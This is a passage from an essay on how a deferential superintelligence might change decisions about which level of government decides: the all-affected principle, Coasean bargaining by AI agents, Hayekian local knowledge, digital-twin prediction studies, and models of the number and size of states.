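If the town decides alone, the music runs until 2 a.m., because every hour is worth something to the town. The town gains $100,000 and the villages lose $82,000, a net gain of $18,000. If everyone within earshot votes, the villagers outnumber the townspeople two to one and can stop the music at ten, so there is no gain. Stopping at midnight is better than either, because the town gains $80,000 and the villages lose $26,000, a net gain of $54,000. The noise after midnight is Pareto-relevant because it costs the villagers more than it is worth to the town. The earlier noise also keeps people awake, but it isn't Pareto-relevant because it is worth more to the town than it costs the villagers.

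The two sides could agree on midnight by bargaining. If the villagers have a right to quiet, the town can pay each village household $26 or a little more for two hours of music. If the town has a right to make noise, the villagers can pay it to stop at midnight. The town would want at least $20 from each village household, and each household would avoid $56 worth of noise. The music ends at midnight either way, but who holds the right determines which side pays the other.

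The closing time can also depend on wealth. If the villagers were poorer and would accept half as much compensation, the hour after midnight would cost them only $12,000, less than the $14,000 it is worth to the town. The festival would then last until 1 a.m. because its neighbours needed money.

Compensation also shows that the first step combines several distinct claims. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz defines the principle as a right to participate, for instance by voting. She distinguishes this from having one's interests considered, having an advocate or being able to plead one's case. The villagers could have all three, and $26 each, without a vote on the festival.

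People have good reason to distrust this offer from a human government, because rulers often forget people whose votes they don't need. A superintelligence that deferred in good faith would not forget them, so the villagers would have less need of a vote to protect their interests. They might still want a vote to govern themselves, but self-government is a stronger reason to let the town decide, since the festival is its own, unless the noise is bad enough to disrupt the villagers' way of life. For example, if the festival fell on the villages' day of mourning, $26 might only insult them.

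### When bargaining costs almost nothing

People rarely strike these bargains, because it takes too much time and money to find a thousand households, agree on a price and enforce the deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued that neighbours could settle such conflicts without a regulator if bargaining were easy. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks AI could make it easy. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent with a detailed model of their preferences. A family whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks more to use their street, and their agent could drop the charge for a neighbour in labour on her way to hospital.

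Others share this expectation. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, expects these agents to greatly cut the costs of searching and negotiating. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes agents that negotiate and verify agreements for the people they represent.

Krier recognizes that one villager might demand $50,000, hoping the town would rather pay than cancel. In his bargaining clubs, members privately state the least they would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same price for everyone. He argues that members then do best by answering honestly, since an inflated figure risks losing the deal without raising the payment. This isn't quite true, because a member whose own figure sets the price can gain by adding a little to it. A superintelligence might learn from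 a villager's sleep how much the noise harms her, but if it used that estimate instead of her answer, it would no longer be deferring to her.

His scheme still needs collective decisions. Courts and democratic politics would decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. People would vote as equals on matters such as a neighbourhood's character. He also thinks the state must forbid some risks outright, such as engineered pandemics, because nobody can sensibly put a price on them. Bargaining would remove thousands of small disputes from the wider level and leave it a few large ones.

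Readers raised several objections on the Cosmos Institute site, which published the essay. One expected people with stronger agents to cheat the rest and bribe the enforcers. Another pointed out that effort is useful because it shows how much people care. If complaining about the festival took no effort, the town could no longer tell a sleepless parent from someone mildly annoyed. A third observed that people could already put prices on much more of life than they do, and that they hate doing so.

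A single honest superintelligence would remove the first worry but create another. Krier pictures many competing agents, but one system acting for both the town and the villages would be negotiating with itself. It would calculate the price, and people might reasonably want to inspect that calculation before calling the result an agreement.

Disagreement about facts is another obstacle. Andrei and Garlappi (2025) argue in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* that regulatory taxes and private bargains both work poorly when people are uncertain or disagree about how much harm an activity does. They propose payments that depend on outcomes everyone can observe later. A superintelligence could settle many of these disputes beforehand, such as whether late-night music harms babies.

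Collective decisions would become easier too. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compare the costs of collective action, private bargaining and putting up with a spillover. A superintelligence could poll all 1,500 households in a second, so the ease of bargaining is not enough to recommend it. The better reason to bargain is that the poll would stop the music at ten.

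A superintelligence could often prevent the spillover altogether. If it could keep the sound out of the villages for $5,000, the music could run until 2 a.m., the town would be $95,000 better off, and the villagers would have nothing to object to. Many decisions that now need a wider authority could then return to the local level.

### When every effect is visible

A superintelligence would also strengthen the second step of the interdependence argument, because it could trace effects that nobody can measure now. In Lopez, the government could not show what one gun in one school cost the national economy. If a superintelligence could measure each step between the gun and the economy, a judge could no longer object that the government was relying on a series of guesses. The valley's schools would then have a measurable effect on every country in the world.

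But a superintelligence's ability to predict whom a decision will affect would also weaken Goodin's reason for including everyone. He included all who might be affected because nobody can know in advance whom a decision will affect. A superintelligence could list the people each option would affect, and how much, before anyone chose. It could then include only those affected above some threshold.

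Suppose a superintelligence found that two hours of music cost a million people in the region one cent each, by tiring nurses and delaying deliveries. Today nobody would send a million one-cent payments, but the superintelligence could do so for almost nothing. After paying them $10,000 in total and the villagers $26,000, the town would still be $44,000 ahead, and no regional vote would be necessary.

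If the festival cost each of eight billion people a tenth of a cent, however, the bill would be $8 million and the town would have to cancel. That seems absurd, since nobody would notice being worse off. Wickard doesn't support sending the bill either. Filburn's wheat mattered because many farmers' small effects fell on one market and moved a price that people did notice. One festival's effects, spread over the whole world, would change nothing that anyone would notice. The bill would be even larger if people could also charge for disliking what strangers do.

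But ten million such festivals would together cost each person $10,000. It would then be reasonable for a wider level to set a charge or limit for festivals in general, while each town decided whether to hold one and how to run it. The threshold would apply to the combined effect of all the festivals on each person. How much freedom the towns had would depend on the limit. Filburn could still decide what to do with his land, but he could grow wheat without a penalty on only 11.1 acres of it.

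## Does a superintelligence that knows more than local people remove the case for local decision?

One reason to move a decision to a wider level is that it harms outsiders, and another is that somebody there would decide better. A town might run its festival badly, for example, even if the festival disturbs nobody. Defenders of local decisions have usually answered the second argument by saying that nobody at the wider level could know enough about the place, but a superintelligence might.

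### Knowledge of time and place

The best-known version of the answer comes from Hayek (1945), who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* against plans to direct a whole economy from one office. He accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that they would not know that a cargo ship was about to leave port half empty, or that a machine was standing idle across town. Some people earn their living by knowing such things, which Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place."

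An office can't simply collect local knowledge, because much of it goes out of date within days. Statistics don't help much, because they add together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot." He thought knowledge of people's aims was scattered in the same way, since only individuals know how much each of their aims matters to them.

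In the 1930s one of his opponents, the Polish economist Oskar Lange, proposed that a planning board find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. Thirty years later Lange thought an electronic computer could solve the equations for an economy in under a second, and he described the market as a calculating device from before the age of electronics. But he admitted that some economic processes were too complicated for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts against real markets.

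Lange's computer could do the arithmetic, but Hayek's main objection was that nobody could supply the numbers to put into the equations. He had already complained that economists who imagine all the knowledge in one mind "assume the problem away." A superintelligence might be able to both collect the numbers and solve the equations. If it could look into every ship's hold and ask every captain when he meant to sail, it could easily find the half-empty ship.

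James C. Scott, a political scientist, made a related case for local decision in 1998, based on the failures of large state projects. His argument relied on skills that people learn by practice and can hardly put into words. A captain who has crossed an ocean hands over to a local pilot at the harbour mouth, because the pilot knows that harbour's currents. A ministry working from maps and forms does badly because it lacks such skills, but a machine that had watched every ship enter the harbour for years might steer as well as the pilot.

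Another of Scott's cases is harder for a superintelligence. In the late eighteenth century, German foresters began replacing mixed woods with rows of a single kind of tree because they counted only timber. Peasants lost fodder, firewood and medicinal plants, and later plantings grew poorly as the soil declined. A superintelligence would have foreseen the soil's decline and noticed the peasants carrying fodder home, but it would still have needed to know how much they valued the old woods compared with the money from the new ones.

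### A small model

The mountain village wants to dam its stream. If it decides alone, it ignores the farmers downstream, who lose S. If a central authority decides, it takes the farmers into account but misjudges what the villagers need, which costs v, and the villagers also lose w, the value they place on deciding for themselves. All three losses are in units of $100,000 a year. Local decision is better whenever S is smaller than v + w.

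| Who would decide centrally | Cost of local decision (S) | Cost of central decision (v + w) | Better level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human ministry | 1 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Local |
| A ministry with a superintelligence | 1 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | Central |
| The same, if villagers value deciding | 1 | 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6 | Local |

With a human ministry, the village should decide even though the farmers suffer, because the ministry's mistakes would do four times as much harm as the farmers bear. A superintelligence nearly eliminates those mistakes, so the ministry should then decide about the same dam. In the third row, the villagers' wish to run their own affairs returns the decision to the village, as it would for any w above 0.9.

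The size of w varies by decision. Villagers may care a great deal about who runs their school and hardly at all about who chooses the diameter of their water pipes. Some philosophers would also object to treating w as a loss to be weighed against gains. If taking over a group's self-government is unjust, as Finnis holds, a slightly larger gain elsewhere doesn't make it acceptable.

The model holds S fixed, but a superintelligence could reduce S as well as v, for instance by arranging payments like those that ended the festival at midnight. If it cut the farmers' losses to 0.05, local decision would be better even if the villagers didn't care who decided. The case for local decision therefore depends heavily on whether the village can use the superintelligence too.

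The model also leaves out any mistakes the villagers make about their own affairs. If they lose 3 a year through such mistakes, the total loss is 4 under local decision and 1.6 under the ministry, so the ministry is the better choice even though the villagers want to decide. The valley's waterworks, with its preventable deaths, is such a case.

### How AI moves decisions towards the centre

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a similar shift in companies. Their basic model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. No contract can cover everything that may happen, so whoever owns the ovens is in a stronger position when they later divide the profits. A manager who owns her café can carry on alone if talks with headquarters fail, which gives her more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

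Suppose nobody can transfer a manager's knowledge to headquarters. Headquarters would gain nothing by owning the ovens, because they are useless without her, and she would have less reason to learn. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that the managers should own the ovens in this case, which is a mathematical version of Hayek's conclusion.

AI changes the case for local decision in two ways. It can turn a café manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own, such as sales records showing that one customer keeps buying peppermint ice cream. It also lets headquarters attend to many more cafés at once.

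Once knowledge can move, the result depends on two quantities. The first, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it has only hers. The second, α, is the share of that effort's value that she could realise without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

The inequality comes from comparing how strongly each arrangement rewards her effort. The parties divide profits by the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they add over all the orders in which they could join. The unit is what her extra effort yields when she and headquarters work only on her café. The part of her reward that depends on ownership is λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Multiplying both by six gives the inequality. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when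 it is the owner. For its ownership to reward her effort more than her own would, coordination would have to multiply the yield of that effort by more than 2.5 if she could realise half the value alone. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

If headquarters can follow only K of a chain's N cafés, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must be above about 12 if headquarters can follow ten cafés, but only above about 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

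Companies started centralizing in this way with much weaker computers. In the 1980s a system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at headquarters came to decide what each store stocked. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find these trends consistent with their model, but they warn that the trends may not predict the effects of much stronger AI. Small shops also lost ground for other reasons, such as economies of scale, so information alone doesn't explain their decline.

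Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect transformative AI to bring significantly more centralization. But knowledge is only part of their condition for centralizing decisions in a place like the valley. There must also be something to gain from coordination, so that λ is well above 1. An electricity grid gains a lot from central direction, but choirs in different villages gain nothing from singing the same hymns. Under this model, even a ministry that knew every singer's taste would have no reason to choose the music.

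Their model also includes only economic output, which amounts to setting w to zero. This omission matters less for a café manager, who can look for another job if she hates taking orders, than for a villager, who would have to leave home to escape them.

On the other side, a superintelligence would weaken the economic reason for local ownership. The manager's incentive to learn the neighbourhood's tastes would no longer matter if a system could discover them by itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that people will then invest less in their own skills. If the villagers stopped learning how to run a waterworks, they would run it worse, which would strengthen the case for taking it away from them.

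### How well can AI predict one person?

The argument for central decision assumes that v becomes small, and v includes mistakes about what particular people want. Researchers have begun to measure something close to these mistakes with "digital twins," language models that receive information about a real person and then answer new questions as that person would.

Some early results were encouraging. Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans to create a digital twin of each person. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, the researchers compared each twin's accuracy with how well the person repeated the same answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the twins were 83 percent as accurate as the people themselves on the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire.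 Models given only demographic facts reached 74 percent. On economic games, the twins reached 66 percent.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They conducted 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. The researchers gave each person's digital twin that person's earlier answers, then asked it the new questions.

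The researchers scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to its person's answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. The researchers also measured correlation, which shows whether the twins predict which people will give higher answers than others.

| What the twin was based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
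| A language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy only slightly over the 14 demographic facts, and the difference could be chance. The answers did help the twins rank people, but the correlation was still weak.

Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Their answers favored hiring by algorithm more than those of the people they represented, and tended to present technology as a safe tool under human control. A system with these faults would poorly predict what devout parents in the valley think about AI tutors.

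In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain how a twin can score well while capturing little about the person it represents. They compared twins with a rule that always predicts the average answer to a question, regardless of the person. The rule scored higher than the twins in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

They then used data from about 2,000 people who had answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that 61.2 percent of the remaining variation was stable between the two occasions. About nine-tenths of the stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz and dislike coriander more than most people do. A person's own earlier answer captured 58 percent of this question-specific part, and the twin captured about 10 percent. *Large Language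 Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires, on which many models stayed close to the population average.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results in their own experiment. They built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 questions that the twins had not seen. The best twins reached an accuracy of 78.8 percent, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times what Peng and colleagues found. The German survey covers jobs, families and household equipment, and answers about these may be easier to predict from one another than answers in newly designed experiments. Results also varied by subject in the data of Ahn and colleagues, where the twins captured about a quarter of the question-specific part of people's support for policies, but less than 1 percent on most other questions.

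A superintelligence might do better than these twins. They had only a questionnaire or an interview to work from, while a superintelligence might have years of conversation with each person. Even the questionnaires contain more information than the twins extracted. An ordinary statistical method that Ahn and colleagues tried, which could also learn from other people's answers to the question, explained 9 percent of the variation around the average in Peng's data, against 4.4 percent for the best twin. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) suggests that predictions are limited more by how a model uses someone's past answers than by how many it has.

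The 61.2 percent limit on what any predictor could explain holds only if nobody can foresee how answers will change from month to month. A system that knew a woman had just lost her job might foresee some of the changes in her answers.

But newer models haven't always predicted individuals better. Ahn and colleagues found that twins built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted individuals less well than twins built on the older GPT-4.1. They used the newer GPT-6 Astra to help edit their paper but didn't score twins built on it. Training models further on human answers made them worse at the question-specific part.

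Present models fit Yudkowsky's guess that a system could predict a population more reliably than it could predict one person. So anyone claiming that a superintelligence had made v small would have to show it person by person, and separately for groups as unusual as the valley's. Until then it would be safer to ask people, since even a person's own month-old answer predicted far better than the twin did.

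### If the centre could predict almost everything

Even if a superintelligence passed such tests, it might be unable to predict some choices. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1982 that people form their preferences by choosing, rather than bringing a finished list to the market, so even an all-knowing designer could not work out the market's result beforehand unless people lacked free will.

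The argument does not need the claim about free will. If the valley held a meeting about what to do with an empty mill, it could choose a school, a workshop or a dance hall, depending on who spoke first and who changed her mind. A superintelligence might know that the chances are 40, 35 and 25 percent. If it cancelled the meeting and built the school, it would probably give the valley something the meeting would not have chosen. This would not be because it had misjudged what the valley wanted, since the valley had no settled preference before the meeting.

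Even if the valley's residents would be happy with any of the three options, as a defender of central decision could argue, a superintelligence that picked one would be making the choice itself, which deference is supposed to prevent. This argument for local decision is much weaker for drinking water, because people know before any meeting that they want it clean.

People also have reason to misstate what they want when somebody else is deciding. Suppose two villages each need 50 truckloads of water, and a central system divides 100 truckloads between them in proportion to what each asks for. If one village asks for 150 and the other for 50, the honest village gets 25. A superintelligence could prevent this by measuring how much water each village uses. But it can't measure how much the villagers value their choir in the same way, and if it takes their word for that, they will exaggerate.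 A village that spends its own budget on water and music has less to gain from exaggerating, although neighbours may still exaggerate to one another.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention two further obstacles to central control. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. Machines also create more situations that nobody can plan for. If every town and company had a capable AI system, a central forecaster would have to predict all of them, including their predictions of what it would do next. The second obstacle mostly disappears if one superintelligence runs everything, because it would largely be predicting itself. Even where the obstacles remain, they are reasons to place a machine locally, but that machine could still follow orders from the capital.

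A better reason to leave the right to decide with local people is that a superintelligence could send them the knowledge they lack. Hayek thought the choice between central and local planning depended on whether it was easier to bring scattered knowledge to one authority or to give individuals the extra knowledge they need. A superintelligence would make both easy. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that headquarters already holds much of a restaurant franchise's valuable know-how, such as marketing. AI could pass it on to a local owner, who could then forecast demand as well as the chain does.

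Goldfarb's argument depends on many people having access to the technology. He expects AI to spread quickly, as the internet did, and cites a finding that 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. Competition between companies might also spread access to stronger systems. If there were only one superintelligence, whoever controlled it would decide whether a village council received the same advice as a ministry.

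Villagers could not read a thousand pages about every movement of their dam's gates, and they wouldn't need to. In Hayek's example of a tin shortage, users of tin don't have to know what caused it, because the higher price is enough to make them use less. A superintelligence could similarly tell the village that each extra day with the gates closed costs the farmers downstream $2,000. If the village also had to pay the farmers that amount, as the festival town paid its neighbours, it would take their losses into account and still run its own dam.

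A village council that has never regretted following a superintelligence's advice may stop discussing its decisions and approve whatever the superintelligence recommends. The villagers could still refuse, and might do so when something they cared about came up, but they would have had little practice at deciding for themselves. To give them practice, the superintelligence could leave some questions open, for instance by describing three plans for the village mill without recommending one.

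Advice also doesn't help when the village knows what its dam does to the farmers and doesn't care. Somebody then has to be able to make the villagers pay the $2,000, and that power has to belong to a level that includes the farmers.

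## Would superintelligence favour larger or smaller political units?

A government covering both the village and the farms downstream could make the villagers pay for their dam, but so could one covering the whole continent. Economists usually treat the best size for a political unit as a trade-off. Larger units spread the cost of governing over more taxpayers and include more of the people each decision affects, while smaller units can fit their rules more closely to what different people want. A superintelligence would change both sides of this trade-off, so it could make the best size for a town or a state either larger or smaller.

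### Cheaper government or better-fitting government

Governments supply services such as courts, armies and disease control, which can protect one person without using up anyone else's protection. Much of the cost is the same for one million people as for ten million. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, therefore expects government to cost less per person in larger countries, and smaller countries spend a larger share of their national income on government. If nothing else mattered, a single world government would be cheapest.

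Everyone in a country has to live with the same legal system, foreign policy and official language. Spolaore contrasts these with sandwiches, where differences in taste do no harm because some people can buy turkey and others chicken. As a country adds regions unlike its existing ones, more of its people live under policies they dislike.

But large countries aren't always more divided than small ones. Spolaore compares countries to houses before central heating. People in cold places built small houses, which could still be colder than the large houses of warm places. Similarly, people who disagree a great deal may form small states because a large one would be unbearable.

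The American economist Wallace Oates stated the case for small units as a theorem in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If local governments can supply a service as cheaply as a central one, and the service does not affect people elsewhere, then people are at least as well off when each place chooses its own amount as when every place receives the same amount. If one town wants its library open 20 hours a week and another wants 60, a national rule of 40 hours leaves each town 20 hours from what it wants.

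The theorem assumes that the centre treats every place alike. Economists have defended this assumption by arguing that ministries know too little about each place to do otherwise, but a ministry with a superintelligence might know enough to open one library for 20 hours and the other for 60. Economists also argue that voters may resent a government that gives their neighbours three times as much. This could remain a problem even if the town with the shorter hours had asked for them.

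Charles Tiebout had already suggested, in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), that people could show what they want by moving. If many towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, each household can settle in the one it likes best, and towns fill up with people who agree. Tiebout made the strong assumptions that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so they don't have to stay near a job. He also assumed that no town's services affect another town, and that each town tries to reach the population at which its services are cheapest.

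The oddest assumption in Tiebout's model is that people live on dividends, so jobs don't limit where they can live. Few people have ever lived that way, but the assumption would be close to true if machines did most of the work and everyone received a share of the proceeds. A superintelligence could also tell a family what its life would be like in each of ten thousand towns, but moving would still be hard if a grandmother refused to leave.

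Easier moving could help towns run their own libraries but stop them from supporting their own poor. When people can move easily, a town that helps the poor generously will attract people who need help and lose people who pay for it. Begg, Cremer and colleagues (1993), in *Making Sense of Subsidiarity*, thought too few Europeans moved between countries for this to justify central control of income tax and social security. But if workers became much more mobile, they argued, the welfare state could survive only by centralisation.

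### How many governments would be best?

Spolaore and another economist, Alberto Alesina, modelled the trade-off in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). They imagine the world's people spread evenly along a line of length 1, with neighbours wanting similar policies. Each country occupies a stretch of the line and sets its policy at the midpoint. Someone at distance d from the midpoint loses g × a × d, where g is the value of having a government and a is how quickly that value falls with distance. Each government costs k, however many people it serves.

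If there are N countries of equal size, each is 1/N long, and its people live on average 1/(4N) from the midpoint. The total cost per person is then

C(N) = ga/(4N) + kN.

The first part, the cost of living under policies that don't quite fit, falls as the number of countries rises. The second part, the cost of paying for governments, rises. Setting the derivative of C(N) to zero gives the efficient number of countries:

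N* = √(ga/4k).

Suppose ga is 4 and k is 0.04, in thousands of dollars a year for each person in the world. Then N* is 5. Each person pays $200 a year in taxes and loses another $200, on average, from policies that don't suit them. The table shows what happens if AI cuts either cost, or both, a hundredfold.

| What AI makes cheaper | ga | k | Efficient number of governments | Total cost per person |
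|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.04 | 5 | $400 |
| Running a government | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | $40 |
| Fitting policy to each person | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | $50 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 5 | $4 |

In the third row, the formula gives half a government, so the best possible number is one. When both costs fall equally, the efficient number does not change. Cheaper administration favours smaller units and better-fitting policy favours larger ones, so the direction of change depends on which cost falls more.

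This will vary by issue. AI could run a tax office or a court registry for very little, which lowers k. It could also help a government treat people individually, which lowers ga. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives the example of the American tax authority, whose simple software picks claimants of a tax credit for low earners to audit because their returns are easy to check automatically. These audits fall unusually often on Black single mothers. Bullock and his co-authors expect more capable systems to take better account of people's circumstances and to handle the complicated returns of the rich.

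A government could tailor lessons, taxes and perhaps even speed limits to each person in this way. It could not give everyone a separate official language, and a shared day of rest would disappear if each person chose a different day. For matters like these, k would fall much more than ga, and the efficient number of governments would rise.

If a government could tailor its policy on some matter perfectly to each person, one world government might serve as well as fifty. Whether people called this a decision by humanity or by individuals would hardly matter until the government refused someone a policy she wanted.

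People would not necessarily choose the efficient number of countries. A resident at the border lives twice as far from the policy as the average resident but pays the same taxes, so she would prefer a smaller country. On the figures in the first row, there would be about seven countries instead of five if their size were the one that suited border residents best. Alesina and Spolaore find that democracies tend to produce too many countries. An earlier version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* limits this finding to cases without a suitable redistribution scheme. A superintelligence could calculate and deliver such payments, for example by reducing taxes for people who live far from the centre.

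A review by Friedman for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, argues that whether a model predicts too many or too few countries depends on how it treats distance. If losses rise faster than distance, a small group at the edge may suffer badly without enough votes to leave, and there will be too few countries. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, tended to find too many, though his model allows several outcomes. A superintelligence would need to know how strongly people at the edges felt about their situation before it could tell which error was more likely.

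### Armies, markets and cameras

The basic model leaves out spillovers, among other things that affect the size of states. A government that covers both sides of a border can take account of harm that crosses it. But separate governments can also agree on a rule and each carry it out, and Begg and colleagues think they need a central authority only if nobody would believe their promises. They saw no good reason for the European Community to regulate drinking water quality, but a better one for it to manage pollution of the Rhine. A superintelligence trusted by all the countries along a river could check every factory's outflow, so the countries could keep a promise to one another without a common government.

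Defence has been one of the main reasons for large states, although alliances also let small states rely on large ones for protection. *War, peace, and the size of countries* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2005) uses a model of bargaining and war to suggest that clearer international property rights may lead countries to break up, and that local conflicts may then become more numerous. A single superintelligence that prevented invasions would remove the military reason for being large, and could prevent the local conflicts too. Several rival superintelligences would instead favour large states if military strength depended on having more computers and power stations than one's neighbours.

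Similarly, when countries tax or block one another's goods, a country's borders set the size of its market. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg argue in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* that free trade lets even small cultural or linguistic groups form their own countries and prosper. Comparisons between countries support part of this, since a large population does more for income and growth in countries that trade less.

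During the first wave of globalisation, between 1830 and 1914, the number of countries fell from 125 to 54, according to *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016). The paper attributes both this fall and the later rise in the number of countries to long-distance trade becoming cheaper. As trade becomes easier, borders get in the way of more of it, and people can respond by removing borders or by making them easier to cross. If AI could handle customs, translation and differences in commercial law for almost nothing, the second response would be easier, which would favour small countries.

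Surveillance could favour larger political units. Spolaore notes that as a country grows, the costs of administration may cancel out some of the savings from size. Bullock and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system at least as good as skilled people at a wide range of cognitive tasks, to reduce the cost of monitoring. A model could watch every street camera continuously, so officials would no longer have to search recordings after a crime. A national government could then supervise a remote province as closely as the capital's suburbs. But individuals could also use AI to hide what they do, and a town with cheap cameras could do without the help of a national police force. Cheaper monitoring makes large units easier to run, but people wouldn't necessarily be better off in them.

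States have also depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes this dependence as one reason governments were responsive. The dependence also gave discontented regions something to withhold. If machines did the work and the fighting, a province that wanted independence would have less to bargain with, and states could grow or stay larger than their people wished. A superintelligence that deferred to people could restore the province's influence, unless it deferred to the whole country on secession.

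### Governments without territory

In all of these arguments, a government covers one territory and handles many matters. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks call this Type I governance in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (2003). It has a small number of levels, such as town, province and nation, and nobody belongs to two units at the same level. In their Type II governance, each unit does one job, memberships overlap, and people create or abolish units as their needs change. A family in an American suburb may belong to a school district and a water district with different boundaries.

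The economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed many more such units in *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe* (1999). Their "functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions" would each supply one kind of service, raise their own taxes and compete for members, who would not have to live next to one another. Families in the religious valley could run a school authority with people who had moved to a distant city but still wanted their children to have the same lessons.

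Alesina and Spolaore assume that neighbours want similar things. In a city where neighbours disagree, splitting the city into districts would gain little, because each district would contain the same disagreements. But if people who agreed could share a government while living on different streets, each government could fit its members well. A superintelligence could help people find one another, keep track of their memberships and collect the taxes.

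Governments that people join regardless of where they live would not help with matters tied to a place. Two neighbours cannot have different rules about noise in their street at midnight, and a water authority's boundaries have to follow the river. Separate units also affect one another, and the number of pairs that might need to coordinate rises from 45 with ten units to 4,950 with a hundred. A superintelligence could manage all of those relationships, but a citizen who belonged to a hundred governments could not keep up with them all. She would have to let an AI system monitor most of them for her, and would probably have less influence over each than she has over an ordinary town council.

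### What happened when states and towns changed size

The world has many more states than it did in 1945. Spolaore reports that the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1946 to 193 in 2012. Some of that growth came from existing countries joining, but more than twenty states became independent after 1990, through breakups such as those of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, Alesina and Spolaore connect smaller and more numerous countries to democracy and open trade. Their explanation fits the period, but so do others. Many of the new states emerged from colonial empires, where people had reasons to want independence whatever happened to trade.

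Denmark provides better evidence, because it changed the size of many municipalities at once and left others alone. In 2007 it replaced 271 municipalities with 98, raising their average population from about 20,000 to 55,000, according to Decentralization.ua's *Redrawing the map*. Of the old municipalities, 239 merged into 66 new ones and 32 kept their boundaries. *The organization of the local welfare state*, by Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew, describes four studies that compared how the merged municipalities and the 32 changed over the same years. The 32 were not a random sample, so the researchers had to adjust for other differences between the two groups.

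Five years after the Danish municipal mergers, administrative costs had fallen by 10 percent, but administration is only about a tenth of municipal spending, so the saving was about 1 percent of the total. Another study followed eight areas of spending from 2003 to 2014. Larger municipalities spent less on roads and administration but more on labour market programmes, and total spending did not change significantly. The cost of schools, childcare and care for the elderly was unrelated to municipal size. Blom-Hansen and colleagues explain that merging two municipalities does not merge their schools, so each school costs as much to run as before. Exam grades rose almost equally in merged and unmerged municipalities.

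The mergers also affected people's confidence in their ability to take part in politics ("internal political efficacy"), which researchers found was lower in larger municipalities. Other studies found lower turnout, less trust that politicians would respond to citizens, and less satisfaction with local democracy. Most of these effects were small, especially in the long run, but so were the economic benefits. Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure* that there was no compelling reason to expect a net gain from merging.

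Towns of 20,000 and 55,000 people are a poor guide to a government for billions, but the Danish results suggest that scale saves money mainly in administration, the kind of office work AI can probably do most cheaply. If AI did this work, mergers would save even less, while people might still feel they had less influence.

In the model, keeping small units for this reason could become cheap. With the figures in the first row of the table, having 50 governments instead of 5 would cost each person an extra $1,620 a year. If AI cut both costs a hundredfold, the efficient number would still be 5, but having 50 would cost each person only about $16 a year more. Anyone who valued the additional influence at more than that would be better off with the smaller units. People who wanted to live in one large country for the sake of solidarity would also give up very little.

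### Predictions about advanced AI

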